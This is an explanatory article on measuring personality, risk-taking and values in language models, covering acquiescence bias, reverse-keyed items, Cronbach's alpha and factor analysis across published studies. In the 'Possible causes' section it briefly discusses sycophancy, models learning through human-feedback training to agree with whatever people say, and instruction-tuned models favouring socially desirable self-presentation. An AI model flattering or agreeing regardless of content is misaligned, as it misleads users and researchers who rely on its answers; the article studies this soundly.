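The gap is too large to be explained by sample size. With 56 respondents, a correlation of 0.61 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.75, so the smallest bias share among the models could be from about 71% to 88%. The true interval is probably wider, because some of the models are related, but it would have to be far wider to reach the human range. Noise that does not average out would pull both correlations towards zero and make models and people look more alike than they are. Meyer and colleagues consider this effect negligible, since every trait has at least 24 items of each kind.

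The formula also assumes that trait and bias are uncorrelated across respondents, but a violation would matter little. If they correlated at 0.5, a true bias share of 80% would come out as 83%. Differences in how easy the items are to agree with do not affect the share, since adding a constant to every respondent's mean leaves the correlation between forward- and reverse-keyed means unchanged.

The bias share depends on which respondents are in the sample. If a researcher used persona prompts to raise the trait variance in the table from 0.09 to 0.81 and the bias variance stayed at 0.36, the share would drop from 80% to 31%, although the models' tendency to agree had not changed. Repeated runs of a single model with a bias of 1.0 would have a bias variance near zero, so the share would not reflect a bias that shifts every answer by a full point. A researcher should therefore report the average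 bias as well as the share.

### Larger and proprietary models

Of the 56 models, 46 had open weights and between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the other 10 were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. Meyer and colleagues found that the bias was smaller in more capable models but did not disappear.

Meyer and colleagues also calculated the average absolute size of each model's bias across 14 measures that include reverse-keyed items, five for the Big Five traits and nine for risk-taking. The open-weight models averaged 0.48 and the proprietary ones 0.23, with individual models ranging from 0.15 to 0.99. Claude Opus and GPT-5.4, which were among the strongest models when they collected the data in April and May 2026, still had a substantial bias. Because the sample included only ten proprietary models, they did not consider standard significance tests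 appropriate, so the difference between the two groups describes only this sample.

The corresponding figure for people was 0.09, which understates their bias because Meyer and colleagues calculated it from answers averaged over the whole human sample. Averaging lets one person's habit of agreeing cancel another's habit of disagreeing. Each model's figure comes from that model alone. The bias shares are a fairer comparison because they use the differences between individuals in both groups.

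### Possible causes

Sühr and colleagues suggested that the agree bias could come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its replies. If raters prefer replies that agree with them, the model may learn to agree with anything, a tendency often called sycophancy. This would push all models towards agreement. The three models that Sühr and colleagues tested all leaned that way, but three is too few to establish a general direction. In Meyer and colleagues' larger sample, some models leaned towards the top of the scale and others towards the bottom.

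Sycophancy could still explain part of the bias in the models that lean towards agreement. Testing this would require comparing models before and after this training, but Meyer and colleagues tested only models that had already been through it.

A second possibility is that models mishandle negation. Many reverse-keyed items contain a "not", and a model that overlooks it will answer "I do not like parties" as if it were "I like parties". The resulting bias could be positive or negative. A model with a trait of 4 that ignored every negation would average 4 on both kinds of item and appear to have a bias of +1.0. If its trait were 2, the apparent bias would be −1.0.

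Meyer and colleagues tested this by recalculating the correlations using only the reverse-keyed items without a negation. The results for the five traits changed by between −0.03 and +0.08, so overlooked negations cannot explain the positive correlations. The test does not rule out that models miss opposites expressed without a negation, such as "quiet" and "talkative".

Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good, is easy to confuse with acquiescence because many forward-keyed items describe something admirable. But a respondent trying to look good agrees with "I am kind" and disagrees with "I am rude". If its mean answer is 4.6 on forward-keyed items and 1.4 on reverse-keyed items, its trait score is 4.6 and its bias is zero. Social desirability therefore adds to the trait variance in Meyer and colleagues' analysis and cannot account for the 81%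 to 90% of the variance that they attribute to bias. Reverse-keyed items do not protect against it, so the 10% to 19% left for the trait may partly reflect how favorably each model presents itself.

There is good evidence that models favour socially desirable answers. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) compared base models, trained only to continue text, with versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. The comparison suggested that instruction training moved Big Five scores towards socially desirable traits.

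*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) tested whether acquiescence could explain a shift towards socially desirable answers. GPT-4's scores moved towards the desirable end of the scale by an average of 0.81 points when it answered many items in one prompt instead of one at a time. The shift was 0.76 points when every item was forward-keyed, and 0.38 points when every item was reworded so that agreement indicated less of the trait.

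In the trait and bias model, forward-keyed scores equal the trait plus the bias, and flipped reverse-keyed scores equal the trait minus the bias. Averaging the two shifts therefore cancels the bias and leaves about 0.57 points. On this reading, most of the shift comes from social desirability, and acquiescence makes it look larger on forward-keyed items. The calculation assumes that rewording the items changed only their key. Salecha and colleagues note that reverse-keyed items tend to form separate factors from forward-keyed ones, which gives a reason to doubt this assumption.

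Random answering does not explain the bias either. A model answering at random would average close to 3 on both kinds of item, and any bias it showed on one set of items would disappear on the next. Meyer and colleagues found that each model's bias was stable in direction and size, more so within a single questionnaire than between questionnaires and behavioural tasks.

Bias also varied with the subject, averaging 0.51 on the risk measures and 0.30 on the personality measures. Meyer and colleagues suggest that training data may contain more material about personality questionnaires than about tests of risk-taking, which would make models better at answering them consistently. Kriegmair and Wulff found similar variation in word ratings, where the share of variance from a model's own view of a word ranged from 4.8% on one rating scale to 34.0% on another. A researcher therefore cannot measure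 a model's bias on one questionnaire and subtract it from the scores on another.

Meyer and colleagues have not confirmed what causes the bias, but their evidence rules out a uniform tendency to agree, overlooked negations and random noise as the main cause.

### Models that prefer "no"

Studies that ask for a "yes" or "no" answer have reported a bias toward "no", the opposite of acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models 7,595 questions about legal texts, each with two possible answers. Seven of the nine question sets were in English, one was in German and one in Polish. Unlike the items in a personality questionnaire, these questions had correct answers, but Braun phrased them in the ways that surveys do. For a contract clause, the neutral version asked what kind of clause it was, with the options "Valid" and "Void". Other versions asked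 whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether the model disagreed that it was valid. The last two work like a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item, since a consistent respondent must answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other.

Braun expected more agreement in the yes/no versions than in the neutral version and found less. In English, the five models answered "no" to the plain yes/no question between 31% and 203% more often than they had chosen the corresponding option in the neutral version. Four of the five also answered "no" to the "disagree" question more often than they had chosen the corresponding option. Braun concluded that the models tended to answer "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement. The phrasing also changed the answers in German and Polish, but without a consistent pattern.

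The first finding is clear, but Braun's counts do not support the conclusion about the word "no". GPT-4o answered "no" to 1,476 of the English "disagree" questions. Braun reports this as a 17% increase over the 1,265 times it chose the second option in the neutral version. But answering "no" to a "disagree" question endorses the first option, which GPT-4o chose 2,129 times in the neutral version. Compared with that count, its "no" answers fell by 31%. The same comparison shows a fall for all five models.

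The "agree" and "disagree" questions form a forward-keyed and reverse-keyed pair, so they can test for acquiescence without the neutral version. A consistent respondent with no preference for "yes" or "no" would answer "no" to exactly half of the two sets combined. In Braun's English counts, GPT-4o answered "no" 51% of the time, which shows no preference for "no". The four open-weight models did so between 35% and 40% of the time, which shows a preference for "yes". Some of that preference may be confusion rather than bias, because "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" is an awkward question and Braun tried only one wording of each version.

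The neutral version is a poor baseline because the models' answers to it were already skewed. On one set of about 1,250 clauses, Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option for all but five, although that option was correct for only half of them. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 80% when Braun rephrased the question as yes/no. Many of the extra "no" answers therefore corrected a habit of choosing the first option.

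There is a similar dispute over moral questions. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with 490 people. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, so rephrasing the question could change the decision even when the physical action stayed the same. The human participants did not show this tendency. According to 404 Media, Cheung and colleagues suggest that the bias may arise or grow when companies fine-tune models to behave like good chatbots. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, attributes it to the order of the answers and the wording of the question rather than to any change in the models' moral judgement.

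Braun's data cannot separate these explanations because "Yes" always came before "No" in the prompt, so a preference for the first option would look the same as a preference for the word "yes". Similarly, if a 5-point scale always runs from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly", an apparent bias towards agreement could be a bias towards the last option or the highest number. Reverse-keyed items detect all of these biases but do not distinguish between them. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to vary the order and labels of the options separately from the keying of the items.

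## How response bias inflates reliability, and what corrects it

Researchers often support a questionnaire by reporting its internal consistency, or how closely the items of a scale vary together. They usually measure this with Cronbach's alpha, and many treat a value of 0.7 or more as a sign of a reliable scale. But response bias also makes items vary together, so a scale can have a high alpha across language models that do not differ in the trait.

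The standardised form of alpha depends only on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between pairs of items, r, calculated after flipping the reverse-keyed answers:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With an average correlation of 0.61 between items, a three-item scale has an alpha of 1.83 / 2.22 = 0.82 and a ten-item scale has an alpha of 6.1 / 6.49 = 0.94. Alpha does not depend on why the items correlate.

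### How keying changes alpha

In the trait and bias equation from the previous section, a respondent with a high trait gives high answers to any two forward-keyed items, and so does a respondent with a high bias. The correlation between the items is

r = (trait variance + bias variance) / (trait variance + bias variance + noise variance)

The trait and bias variances appear only as a sum, so we can't tell from the correlation how much each contributes. The four invented models in the previous section had a trait variance of 0.09 and a bias variance of 0.36. If the noise variance is 0.29, the correlation is (0.09 + 0.36) / (0.09 + 0.36 + 0.29) = 0.45 / 0.74 = 0.61. It would also be 0.61 if all of the 0.45 came from the trait, or all of it from bias.

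Reverse-keyed items help separate trait variance from bias variance, because flipping a reverse-keyed answer also flips the sign of its bias. The covariance between a forward-keyed item and a flipped reverse-keyed item is therefore the trait variance minus the bias variance. Here the covariance is −0.27 and the correlation is −0.36. The table shows what happens to a ten-item scale as more of its items are reverse-keyed, with the same respondents and variances throughout.

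| Reverse-keyed items out of ten | Average inter-item correlation | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.42 |

Alpha can even fall below zero. A balanced ten-item scale has 20 pairs of items with the same key and 25 with opposite keys. If respondents differ only in bias, same-key pairs correlate at 0.61 and opposite-key pairs at −0.61, so the average correlation is −0.07 and alpha is −1.7.

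A low alpha on a balanced scale is weaker evidence against a trait than it appears. In the last row of the table, the bias cancels when the scorer averages the ten items. The average has a trait variance of 0.09 and a noise variance of 0.029, so the trait accounts for 76% of its variance. Alpha is only 0.42 because the formula counts the bias in each item as noise.

### Twenty-nine instruments

Meyer and colleagues examined the link between keying and consistency in their 56 models. They used 29 instruments, counting each trait or subscale as one. Five were the Big Five scales of the IPIP-NEO-300. They had data from 1,507 people for the other 24, which measured risk-taking through self-report scales or tasks such as choosing between two lotteries. Keying applies to tasks as well. If the riskier lottery is option B in one problem and option A in the next, a model that prefers risk will change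 letters, while one that prefers the letter B will not.

Among the models, instruments with a larger share of reverse-keyed items had lower average inter-item correlations (correlation −0.95, 95% confidence interval −0.98 to −0.90). Instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items had an average inter-item correlation of 0.61 and alphas from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average inter-item correlation was close to zero and alpha was negative, as low as −0.52 on one task.

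The same correlation was −0.41 in people (−0.68 to −0.05), so their consistency also fell somewhat as the share of reverse-keyed items rose. Meyer and colleagues point out that reverse-keyed items may be slightly less valid, and that response bias may contribute in people too. People answered less consistently than models on the mostly forward-keyed instruments and more consistently on the balanced ones, as one would expect if people's consistency comes mainly from the trait.

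The figure of −0.95 describes how closely the instruments follow a line. The confidence interval is probably too narrow because many of the 29 instruments are subscales of the same questionnaire. Even so, the gap between models and people is large and matches the calculation above.

Meyer and colleagues also checked whether the result depended on how they asked the questions. They varied whether the model could see earlier items, whether it wrote an answer or they read the probabilities it assigned to each option, and whether the options ran in standard or reverse order. They also fed each model the recorded answers of the 1,507 people and read its probabilities for the next item. Across all ten conditions, the correlation between keying and consistency ranged from −0.83 to −0.95, and splitting the models at the median size of 7.5 billion parameters changed it by at most 0.09. The proprietary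 models answered only in the standard condition, so the evidence that prompting makes no difference comes from open-weight models.

Reversing the options on every item did not remove the pattern. Under the trait and bias equation, a model that favours the last option still favours it on every item, so its answers remain correlated across items.

### Profiles that depend on the choice of items

A biased model's profile depends on which items the researcher scores. Suppose a model is at the midpoint of 3 on both extraversion and neuroticism and has a bias of 0.6. Its score for either trait is 3.6 on the forward-keyed items and 2.4 on the flipped reverse-keyed items. A researcher who scores extraversion with forward-keyed items and neuroticism with reverse-keyed items would call the model outgoing and calm. A researcher who made the opposite choice would call the same model withdrawn and anxious.

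Meyer and colleagues compared forward-only and reverse-only profiles on the 14 of their measures that had enough items of each kind. The two profiles nearly matched for the average person but diverged for most models, although some proprietary models were almost as stable as humans. If a published questionnaire happens to have mostly forward-keyed items for one trait and mostly reverse-keyed items for another, response bias alone will create a difference between the two traits. Meyer and colleagues therefore call for re-examining the profiles and reliability figures already published for language models.

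### What alpha can show for value questionnaires

The Portrait Values Questionnaire has no reverse-keyed items in any version. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, describes every item as a portrait of someone who holds a value, so a higher similarity rating always means a higher score. Items with a negative word are also forward-keyed, such as "It is important to her never to annoy anyone", which measures conformity. The scoring instructions for *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)*, both adapted from the PVQ-40, also have no reverse scoring.

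Reversing the number codes for every item does not separate bias from values. GESIS, a German social science institute, documents a version of the PVQ-21 in which 1 means "Very much like me" and 6 means "Not like me at all", so the scorer has to invert every answer. A model that favours high numbers would appear to reject every value on this version and to endorse every value on the PVQ-RR, where 6 means "very much like me".

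Both versions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire have the same weakness, because all their scored items are forward-keyed. The MFQ-30 includes an unscored item on whether being good at maths is relevant to right and wrong. This item can flag a respondent who rates everything as relevant, but a single item gives only a crude estimate of the size of the bias.

The table compares the average alphas Schwartz reports for people with the alphas that an average inter-item correlation of 0.61 would produce. Meyer and colleagues found that correlation in models on mostly forward-keyed instruments.

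| Version | Items per value | Average alpha in people (range) | Alpha if the average correlation is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ-21, ten values | 2 (universalism has 3) | 0.57 (0.41–0.70) | 0.76 |
| PVQ-40, ten values | 4 on average | 0.64 (0.47–0.75) | 0.86 |
| PVQ-RR, 19 values | 3 | 0.72 (0.48–0.84) | 0.82 |

Bias alone could therefore give models a higher alpha than people have. Meyer and colleagues tested only personality and risk-taking, so applying this to value scales is an extrapolation. Still, a researcher who finds that a value scale is more consistent across models than across people should suspect bias before concluding that models have more coherent values.

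Alpha can be low in people for ordinary reasons, such as a scale having few items. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, found that the PVQ-RR measured 15 of its 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. They accepted alphas above 0.60 because each value has only three items. Humility is one of the least reliable. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, its alpha was below 0.50 in all but the two oldest age groups, and the proposed explanation was that three items cannot capture such a broad idea. An alpha of 0.82 for humility across a set of language models would therefore be hard to attribute to humility itself.

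On a forward-keyed scale, a low alpha is more informative than a high one. A low alpha means that neither the trait nor the bias separates the models much compared with the noise, so the scale is of little use for ranking them. A high alpha means that the trait, the bias or both separate the models consistently, but it doesn't show which.

Alpha also does not show that the items measure a single thing. If a ten-item scale consists of two unrelated groups of five items, with correlations of 0.6 within each group and zero between them, the average correlation is 0.27 and alpha is 0.78. Sühr and colleagues found a case like this when Llama 2 answered the BFI-2 under 100 personas. Its average alpha was 0.94, compared with 0.87 in people, but a factor model with one factor per trait fitted its answers very poorly. They concluded that alpha cannot be read as reliability unless the factor model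 behind it fits.

Personas can produce a misleading alpha without any response bias. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) compared simulated people with the participants in an earlier study of retirement attitudes. Personas built from seven demographic facts, such as age, income and occupation, had alphas close to the human ones. But their answers rose and fell together within a narrow range, which the paper attributes to stereotyping. Adding reverse-keyed items would probably not expose this, since a stereotyped persona can still respond to the content of every item.

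### Balanced keying and the acquiescence factor

The most direct correction is to give each scale equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, so that the bias cancels in the average. If a scale has items of both kinds but in unequal numbers, the scorer can average each kind separately and take the midpoint of the two averages. The model in the previous section with a trait of 3.2 averaged 4.2 on forward-keyed items and 2.2 on flipped reverse-keyed ones. If the scale has eight forward-keyed items and two reverse-keyed ones, averaging all ten gives 3.8, while the midpoint gives 3.2. The midpoint is noisier, because half of the score depends on two items.

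Balanced keying does not correct for social desirability. It also requires new reverse-keyed items for the PVQ, which need their own validation. It isn't obvious how to write them. A reversed wealth item could describe someone who is indifferent to wealth or someone who avoids it, and avoiding wealth may express a different value.

Reverse-keyed items help only if the researcher scores them correctly. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) corrects an earlier audit of 37 models as survey respondents. In that audit, the human answers to 13 reverse-keyed items had already been flipped, but the models' answers had not. Fixing this changed the correlations, the alphas and the ranking of the models. The audit had also calculated acquiescence as the forward mean minus the reverse mean, which measures the trait instead. The published shift for GPT-5.4-mini was +1.29, and the corrected one was +0.21 standard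 deviations. The audit had 68 items and 37 models, the same as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study of Lithuanian employees. If it is the same study, its finding that simulated employees answered too consistently needs rechecking.

A researcher who wants to test a factor structure can model the bias instead of cancelling it. This means adding an acquiescence factor to the CFA:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + acquiescence + noise

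The analyst fits the equation to the raw answers, before reverse-scoring any items. Trait loadings are positive for forward-keyed items and negative for reverse-keyed ones, while acquiescence enters every item with a weight of 1. This difference lets the software separate the trait from acquiescence. Soto and John, who developed the BFI-2, used such a factor in their human validation. Sühr and colleagues report that a model with three facets for each trait and an acquiescence factor fit acceptably or nearly so in both of their human samples.

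Sühr and colleagues tried the same statistical model on answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The fitting procedure did not converge for any of the three language models in any prompt set-up, so they could not calculate fit indices. They had 100 completed questionnaires per set-up, and the procedure might converge with a larger sample. The method also assumes that the bias shifts every item by the same amount.

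An acquiescence factor does little to help with the PVQ because, if every item is forward-keyed, a factor that raises all the answers is indistinguishable from values that all correlate positively with each other.

### Ipsative centring

Schwartz centres each respondent's PVQ scores on that respondent's overall average, because he reasons that values influence behaviour through the trade-offs between them. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) used the same step in *Value Portrait*, where 44 language models rated how similar written replies were to their "own thoughts". The models put benevolence, security and self-direction first, and gave less weight to tradition, power and achievement.

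Centring removes any bias that adds the same amount to every answer, so it is a simple check on alpha. With the variances used earlier, a three-item PVQ-RR scale has an alpha of 0.82 before centring and, if the 19 values are unrelated to each other, about 0.45 after. A scale whose alpha stays high after centring has more support than one with only a high raw alpha.

Centring also removes real information. A model that averages 4.8 over all items and 5.4 on benevolence gets the same centred benevolence score, +0.6, as a model that averages 3.6 and 4.2. The first model may agree more readily, or it may treat all the values as more important, and centring discards the difference either way. Borg and Bardi show that a person's average rating can itself be meaningful.

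Centring cannot fully correct response bias when the end of the scale cuts answers off. Suppose a model's values average 4.0, its benevolence is 5.5 and response bias adds 1.0 to its answers. The bias raises the overall average to about 5.0, but benevolence can only rise to 6, the top of the scale. The centred benevolence score is therefore about +1.0 instead of +1.5.

Centred scores also cause problems in factor analysis. If three raw answers are 5, 4 and 3, the centred answers are 1, 0 and −1. Centred answers always add up to zero, so the first two determine the third. In the same way, any one of the 57 centred PVQ-RR items can be calculated from the other 56. The items' covariance matrix is therefore singular (its determinant is zero), as it was with 56 models and 60 items, and the standard CFA method fails. Adding respondents does not help here. To fit a CFA, an analyst must either use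 the raw answers, with the bias still in them, or drop an item and accept a distorted structure. Schwartz's manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), specifies which analyses should use centred scores.

Centring also affects the correlations that the circle of values predicts. If a researcher centres four scores of equal variance on their own average, the average correlation between them becomes −1/3, even if the raw scores are unrelated. With 19 scores it is −1/18. A negative correlation between power and benevolence after centring is therefore partly a result of the arithmetic, especially when the researcher groups the values into a few broad categories.

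### Ranking and reversed response scales

Forced ranking avoids agreement bias because a respondent cannot put every value first. Schwartz's older questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, uses part of this idea by having respondents pick their most and least important values before rating the rest. Ranks have the same drawbacks as centred scores, because they add up to a fixed total and do not show whether a respondent cares about all the values or none of them.

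Ranking can also replace one bias with another in language models. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which GPT-4 chose the same option slot up to 91.67% of the time, and the bias went away only when the researchers averaged over all 32 versions of the prompt. Findings from other studies in the review differ on whether models prefer an option because of its position or its label. The usual remedy is to present the options in every position. Comparing ten values in pairs takes 45 questions, or 90 with both orders, and comparing 19 values in both orders takes 342. Even then, the answers may contain little information, since one study in the review found that models' survey answers were close to random after correcting for order and labels.

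Meyer and colleagues propose a correction that takes less work, but they have not tested it. The researcher keeps the wording of the items and reverses the response scale on half of them, so that 6 means "very much like me" on some items and "not like me at all" on others. Suppose that a model's benevolence is 4.0 and its bias toward high numbers adds 0.8 to each answer. On the standard scale it answers 4.8. On the reversed scale, an unbiased answer would be 3, so it answers 3.8, which the scorer converts to 7 − 3.8 = 3.2. The average of 4.8 and 3.2 is the correct 4.0. The PVQ-RR has three items per value, which cannot be split evenly, so the scorer would have to average the standard and reversed items separately before combining them.

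This works only if the bias is towards a number or a position. A model inclined to say "like me" would answer 4.8 on the standard scale and 2.2 on the reversed one. The scorer would convert 2.2 back to 4.8, and the bias would remain. Changing the scale's direction might also confuse a model that sees all the items in one conversation.

Han and colleagues used a related method. They presented each item in six prompts, three of which listed the options in reverse order, and averaged the answers. This requires more prompts but shows which kind of bias a model has, if the researcher compares the two orders before averaging. If the converted scores are higher in one order, the model favours a position or a number, and reversing the scale on half the items should help. If a model gives every value a high score in both orders, it could be agreeing regardless of content or really endorsing the values,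 and only reverse-keyed items can separate the two.

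## Testing whether the human factor structure appears

Because response bias alone can give a scale a high alpha, researchers use factor analysis to see what the items have in common. In people, answers to the extraversion items of the BFI-2 mostly vary together, separately from answers to the items about kindness or tidiness. If the questionnaire measures the same traits in language models, the models' answers should group in the same way. Researchers check this in a set order because an error at one step can invalidate the later ones.

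### From answers to a loading matrix

The analyst can flip the answers to reverse-keyed items before any analysis, as Peereboom and colleagues did, or keep the raw answers and expect those items to load with the opposite sign, as Sühr and colleagues did. Both methods work equally well.

The Bartlett and KMO checks for factorability come next. Peereboom and colleagues also calculated the share of each item's variance that the other items could predict. They took a share above 0.9 as a sign that an item nearly duplicates others, and a share below 0.1 as a sign that it is only weakly related to them.

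The analyst then runs an exploratory factor analysis (EFA) or a principal component analysis (PCA) and inspects the loading matrix, which has one row per item and one column per factor or component. Many analysts keep as many columns as there are eigenvalues above 1. A component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it accounts for when each item contributes a variance of 1. The software then rotates the solution, choosing axes so that each item loads mainly on one column.

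Suppose a questionnaire has one forward-keyed and one reverse-keyed item for each of two unrelated traits, extraversion and agreeableness. The trait and bias equation used to detect acquiescence gives the loadings for two invented groups of respondents. In group 1, the variance of each answer is 0.55 from the trait, 0.05 from bias and 0.40 from noise. In group 2, these values are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30.

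| Item, after flipping | Group 1, component 1 | Group 1, component 2 | Group 2, component 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, forward-keyed | 0.87 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Extraversion, reverse-keyed | 0.87 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Agreeableness, forward-keyed | 0 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Agreeableness, reverse-keyed | 0 | 0.87 | −0.69 |

In group 1, two components have eigenvalues of 1.5, and each matches a trait. Every item loads on only one component, a pattern psychologists call simple structure. In group 2, only one component has an eigenvalue above 1, and it separates forward-keyed items from reverse-keyed ones regardless of trait. It accounts for 48% of the variance, compared with 38% for each component in group 1. A large first component is therefore not evidence of a trait until the analyst has checked which items load on it.

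### Fitting the human model

In a CFA, the researcher writes down the human loading matrix beforehand, with most loadings set to zero, and the software estimates the rest.

The BFI-2 has 12 extraversion items, which have 78 variances and covariances. A model with one extraversion factor has 24 parameters to estimate (12 loadings and 12 noise variances), which leaves 54 degrees of freedom. In a large sample, a correct model would have a chi-square of about 54, so the amount above 54 is the excess misfit. The analyst also fits a baseline model in which no items are related, which has 66 degrees of freedom here. The usual fit indices combine these numbers:

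excess = chi-square − degrees of freedom

CFI = 1 − model excess / baseline excess

TLI = (B − M) / (B − 1), where B and M are chi-square divided by degrees of freedom for the baseline and the model

RMSEA = √(model excess / (model degrees of freedom × (respondents − 1)))

Suppose that 100 respondents give a chi-square of 144 for the extraversion model and 466 for the baseline. These values exceed their degrees of freedom by 90 and 400, so the CFI is 0.78, the TLI is 0.73 and the RMSEA is 0.13. Conventional cut-offs require a CFI and TLI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06. To meet all three, the model's chi-square would have to fall to about 70.

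The indices can disagree. If the items barely correlate, the baseline chi-square might be only 166 and the model's 90. The CFI then falls to 0.64, but the RMSEA improves to 0.08 because there are few correlations for the model to misfit. A researcher who reports only the RMSEA could conclude that the model fits reasonably well when the items have almost no shared structure.

Reliability is checked last, because alpha is not very informative about it unless the factor model fits. The same applies to hierarchical omega, which Sühr and colleagues also calculated. It is the proportion of variance in a scale's total score that comes from the factor all its items share.

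### The first tests, in 2023 and 2024

Sühr and colleagues followed these steps with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which newer models have long since replaced. They gave each model the BFI-2 under their 100 personas, once with all the items in one conversation and once with each item in a new conversation. They also tested the models with planted first answers. No model in any set-up produced the block pattern that the BFI-2 shows in people. Only GPT-4 showed some sign of separating forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items.

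The CFA results for the persona set-ups are below. The first number in each pair is for one conversation and the second is for separate conversations. The one-trait figures are averages over the five traits.

| Respondents | Alpha | One-trait CFI | One-trait RMSEA | Five-trait CFI | Five-trait RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 / 0.85 | 0.49 / 0.47 | 0.65 / 0.33 | 0.32 / 0.29 | 0.39 / 0.20 |
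| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.51 | 0.10 / 0.17 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.10 / 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.78 / 0.74 | 0.13 / 0.18 | 0.58 / 0.53 | 0.12 / 0.12 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

All the alphas are at least 0.7, but none of the factor models fits. In the single-conversation results, Llama 2 has the highest alpha and the worst fit.

When Sühr and colleagues modelled one trait at a time, GPT-4's answers in one conversation fitted about as well as people's. The difference appeared when a single factor model had to separate all five traits. The human five-trait figures come from a different questionnaire, the 50-item IPIP markers, so the difference between 0.58 and 0.71 is only a rough guide. Sühr and colleagues also split each trait into its three facets, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy for extraversion. This raised the human CFI to 0.90 and lowered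 GPT-4's to between 0.50 and 0.55. They had fixed the facets to be uncorrelated, which lowers the fit when facets are in fact correlated. The human value came from Soto and John's original study of the BFI-2, so the comparison holds only if they imposed the same constraint.

A hundred questionnaires is also a small sample for 60 items, which inflates chi-square. If 100 respondents answered 60 unrelated items, the baseline chi-square would average about 2,330 on 1,770 degrees of freedom, roughly 1.3 times what it should be. If the chi-square of a correct five-trait model were inflated by the same factor, its CFI would be about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.80 for GPT-3.5, given the baseline misfit implied by the table. A correct model could therefore have missed the cut-off of 0.95 in this study, but the sample size cannot explain values of 0.58 and 0.36.

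Peereboom and colleagues used a larger sample, comparing 365 people, after excluding careless respondents, with about 400 runs of each GPT model. Only the HEXACO-60 answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were suitable for factor analysis. In the CFA for GPT-3.5, some estimated correlations between factors were above 1.0, which is impossible. For GPT-4, the software found no solution.

They then ran an EFA, which suggested seven factors for people, seven for GPT-4 and five for GPT-3.5. The human factors were recognisable, with one extra factor and a few items that loaded on two factors or none. In both GPT models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items from different traits. This resembles group 2 in the earlier example, and could arise if the models' tendency to agree varied from run to run. Two of GPT-4's smaller factors made sense, since each contained items from only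 one trait (honesty-humility or emotionality), but each had very few items.

*Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) found similar problems with a questionnaire about how students learn. The reverse-keyed items did not group with the rest of their scale in the answers of three language models. For the two most promising models, Claude and Gemini, the items on study strategies, interest in the subject and self-regulation merged into one factor. In Gemini's answers, a reverse-keyed item about struggling to identify the main ideas in a text loaded with the test anxiety items. The item describes a difficulty, so the answers may have reflected its negative tone instead of the skill it was written to measure.

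### What the averages alone would have suggested

Peereboom and colleagues also compared average scores, as most earlier studies had. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-3.5 averaged 1.68 for sadistic cruelty, while people averaged 1.15. The difference was statistically significant, and they point out that it could have led researchers to conclude that GPT-3.5 was unsafe.

The spread of GPT-3.5's scores on the four dark traits suggests that it occasionally chose the top option throughout a run. Its scores averaged 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 6, with a standard deviation of 1.66. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is √((6 − 1.68) × (1.68 − 1)) = 1.71, and scores can come this close to the limit only if nearly all of them are at the two ends of the scale. For example, if 14% of the scores were 6 and the rest were 1, the average would be 1.70. The average and standard deviation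 were also almost the same on all four traits, as expected if the model gave the same answer to every item in those runs. One possible cause is that the model, which answered a long list of items in one reply, sometimes repeated the same answer code.

GPT-4's answers to the dark traits questionnaire did not pass the checks for factorability, but its scores on the dark traits still correlated between −0.22 and −0.24 with its honesty-humility scores. These correlations were mostly weaker than in people but had the expected sign, so researchers who relied on scores alone might have taken them as evidence that the questionnaires were valid for GPT-4.

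### Humour styles in six open-weight models

*Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (Münker, 2025) compared whole patterns of correlations instead of fitting a factor model. Two sizes each of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models answered the Humor Styles Questionnaire 1,000 times without personas, and each model could see its previous five answers. The questionnaire has 32 items on four styles of humour, such as teasing others or joking to cope with stress.

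The 32 items form 496 pairs. Münker listed the 496 correlations for each model and for 1,071 people, then calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists:

similarity = sum of products / √(sum of squares in list 1 × sum of squares in list 2)

A similarity of 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. Random samples of 100 people had an average similarity of 0.82 to each other. The six models' similarities to the full human sample ranged from −0.07 to 0.16 and averaged 0.05. Münker concluded that the models represent psychological constructs fundamentally differently from people.

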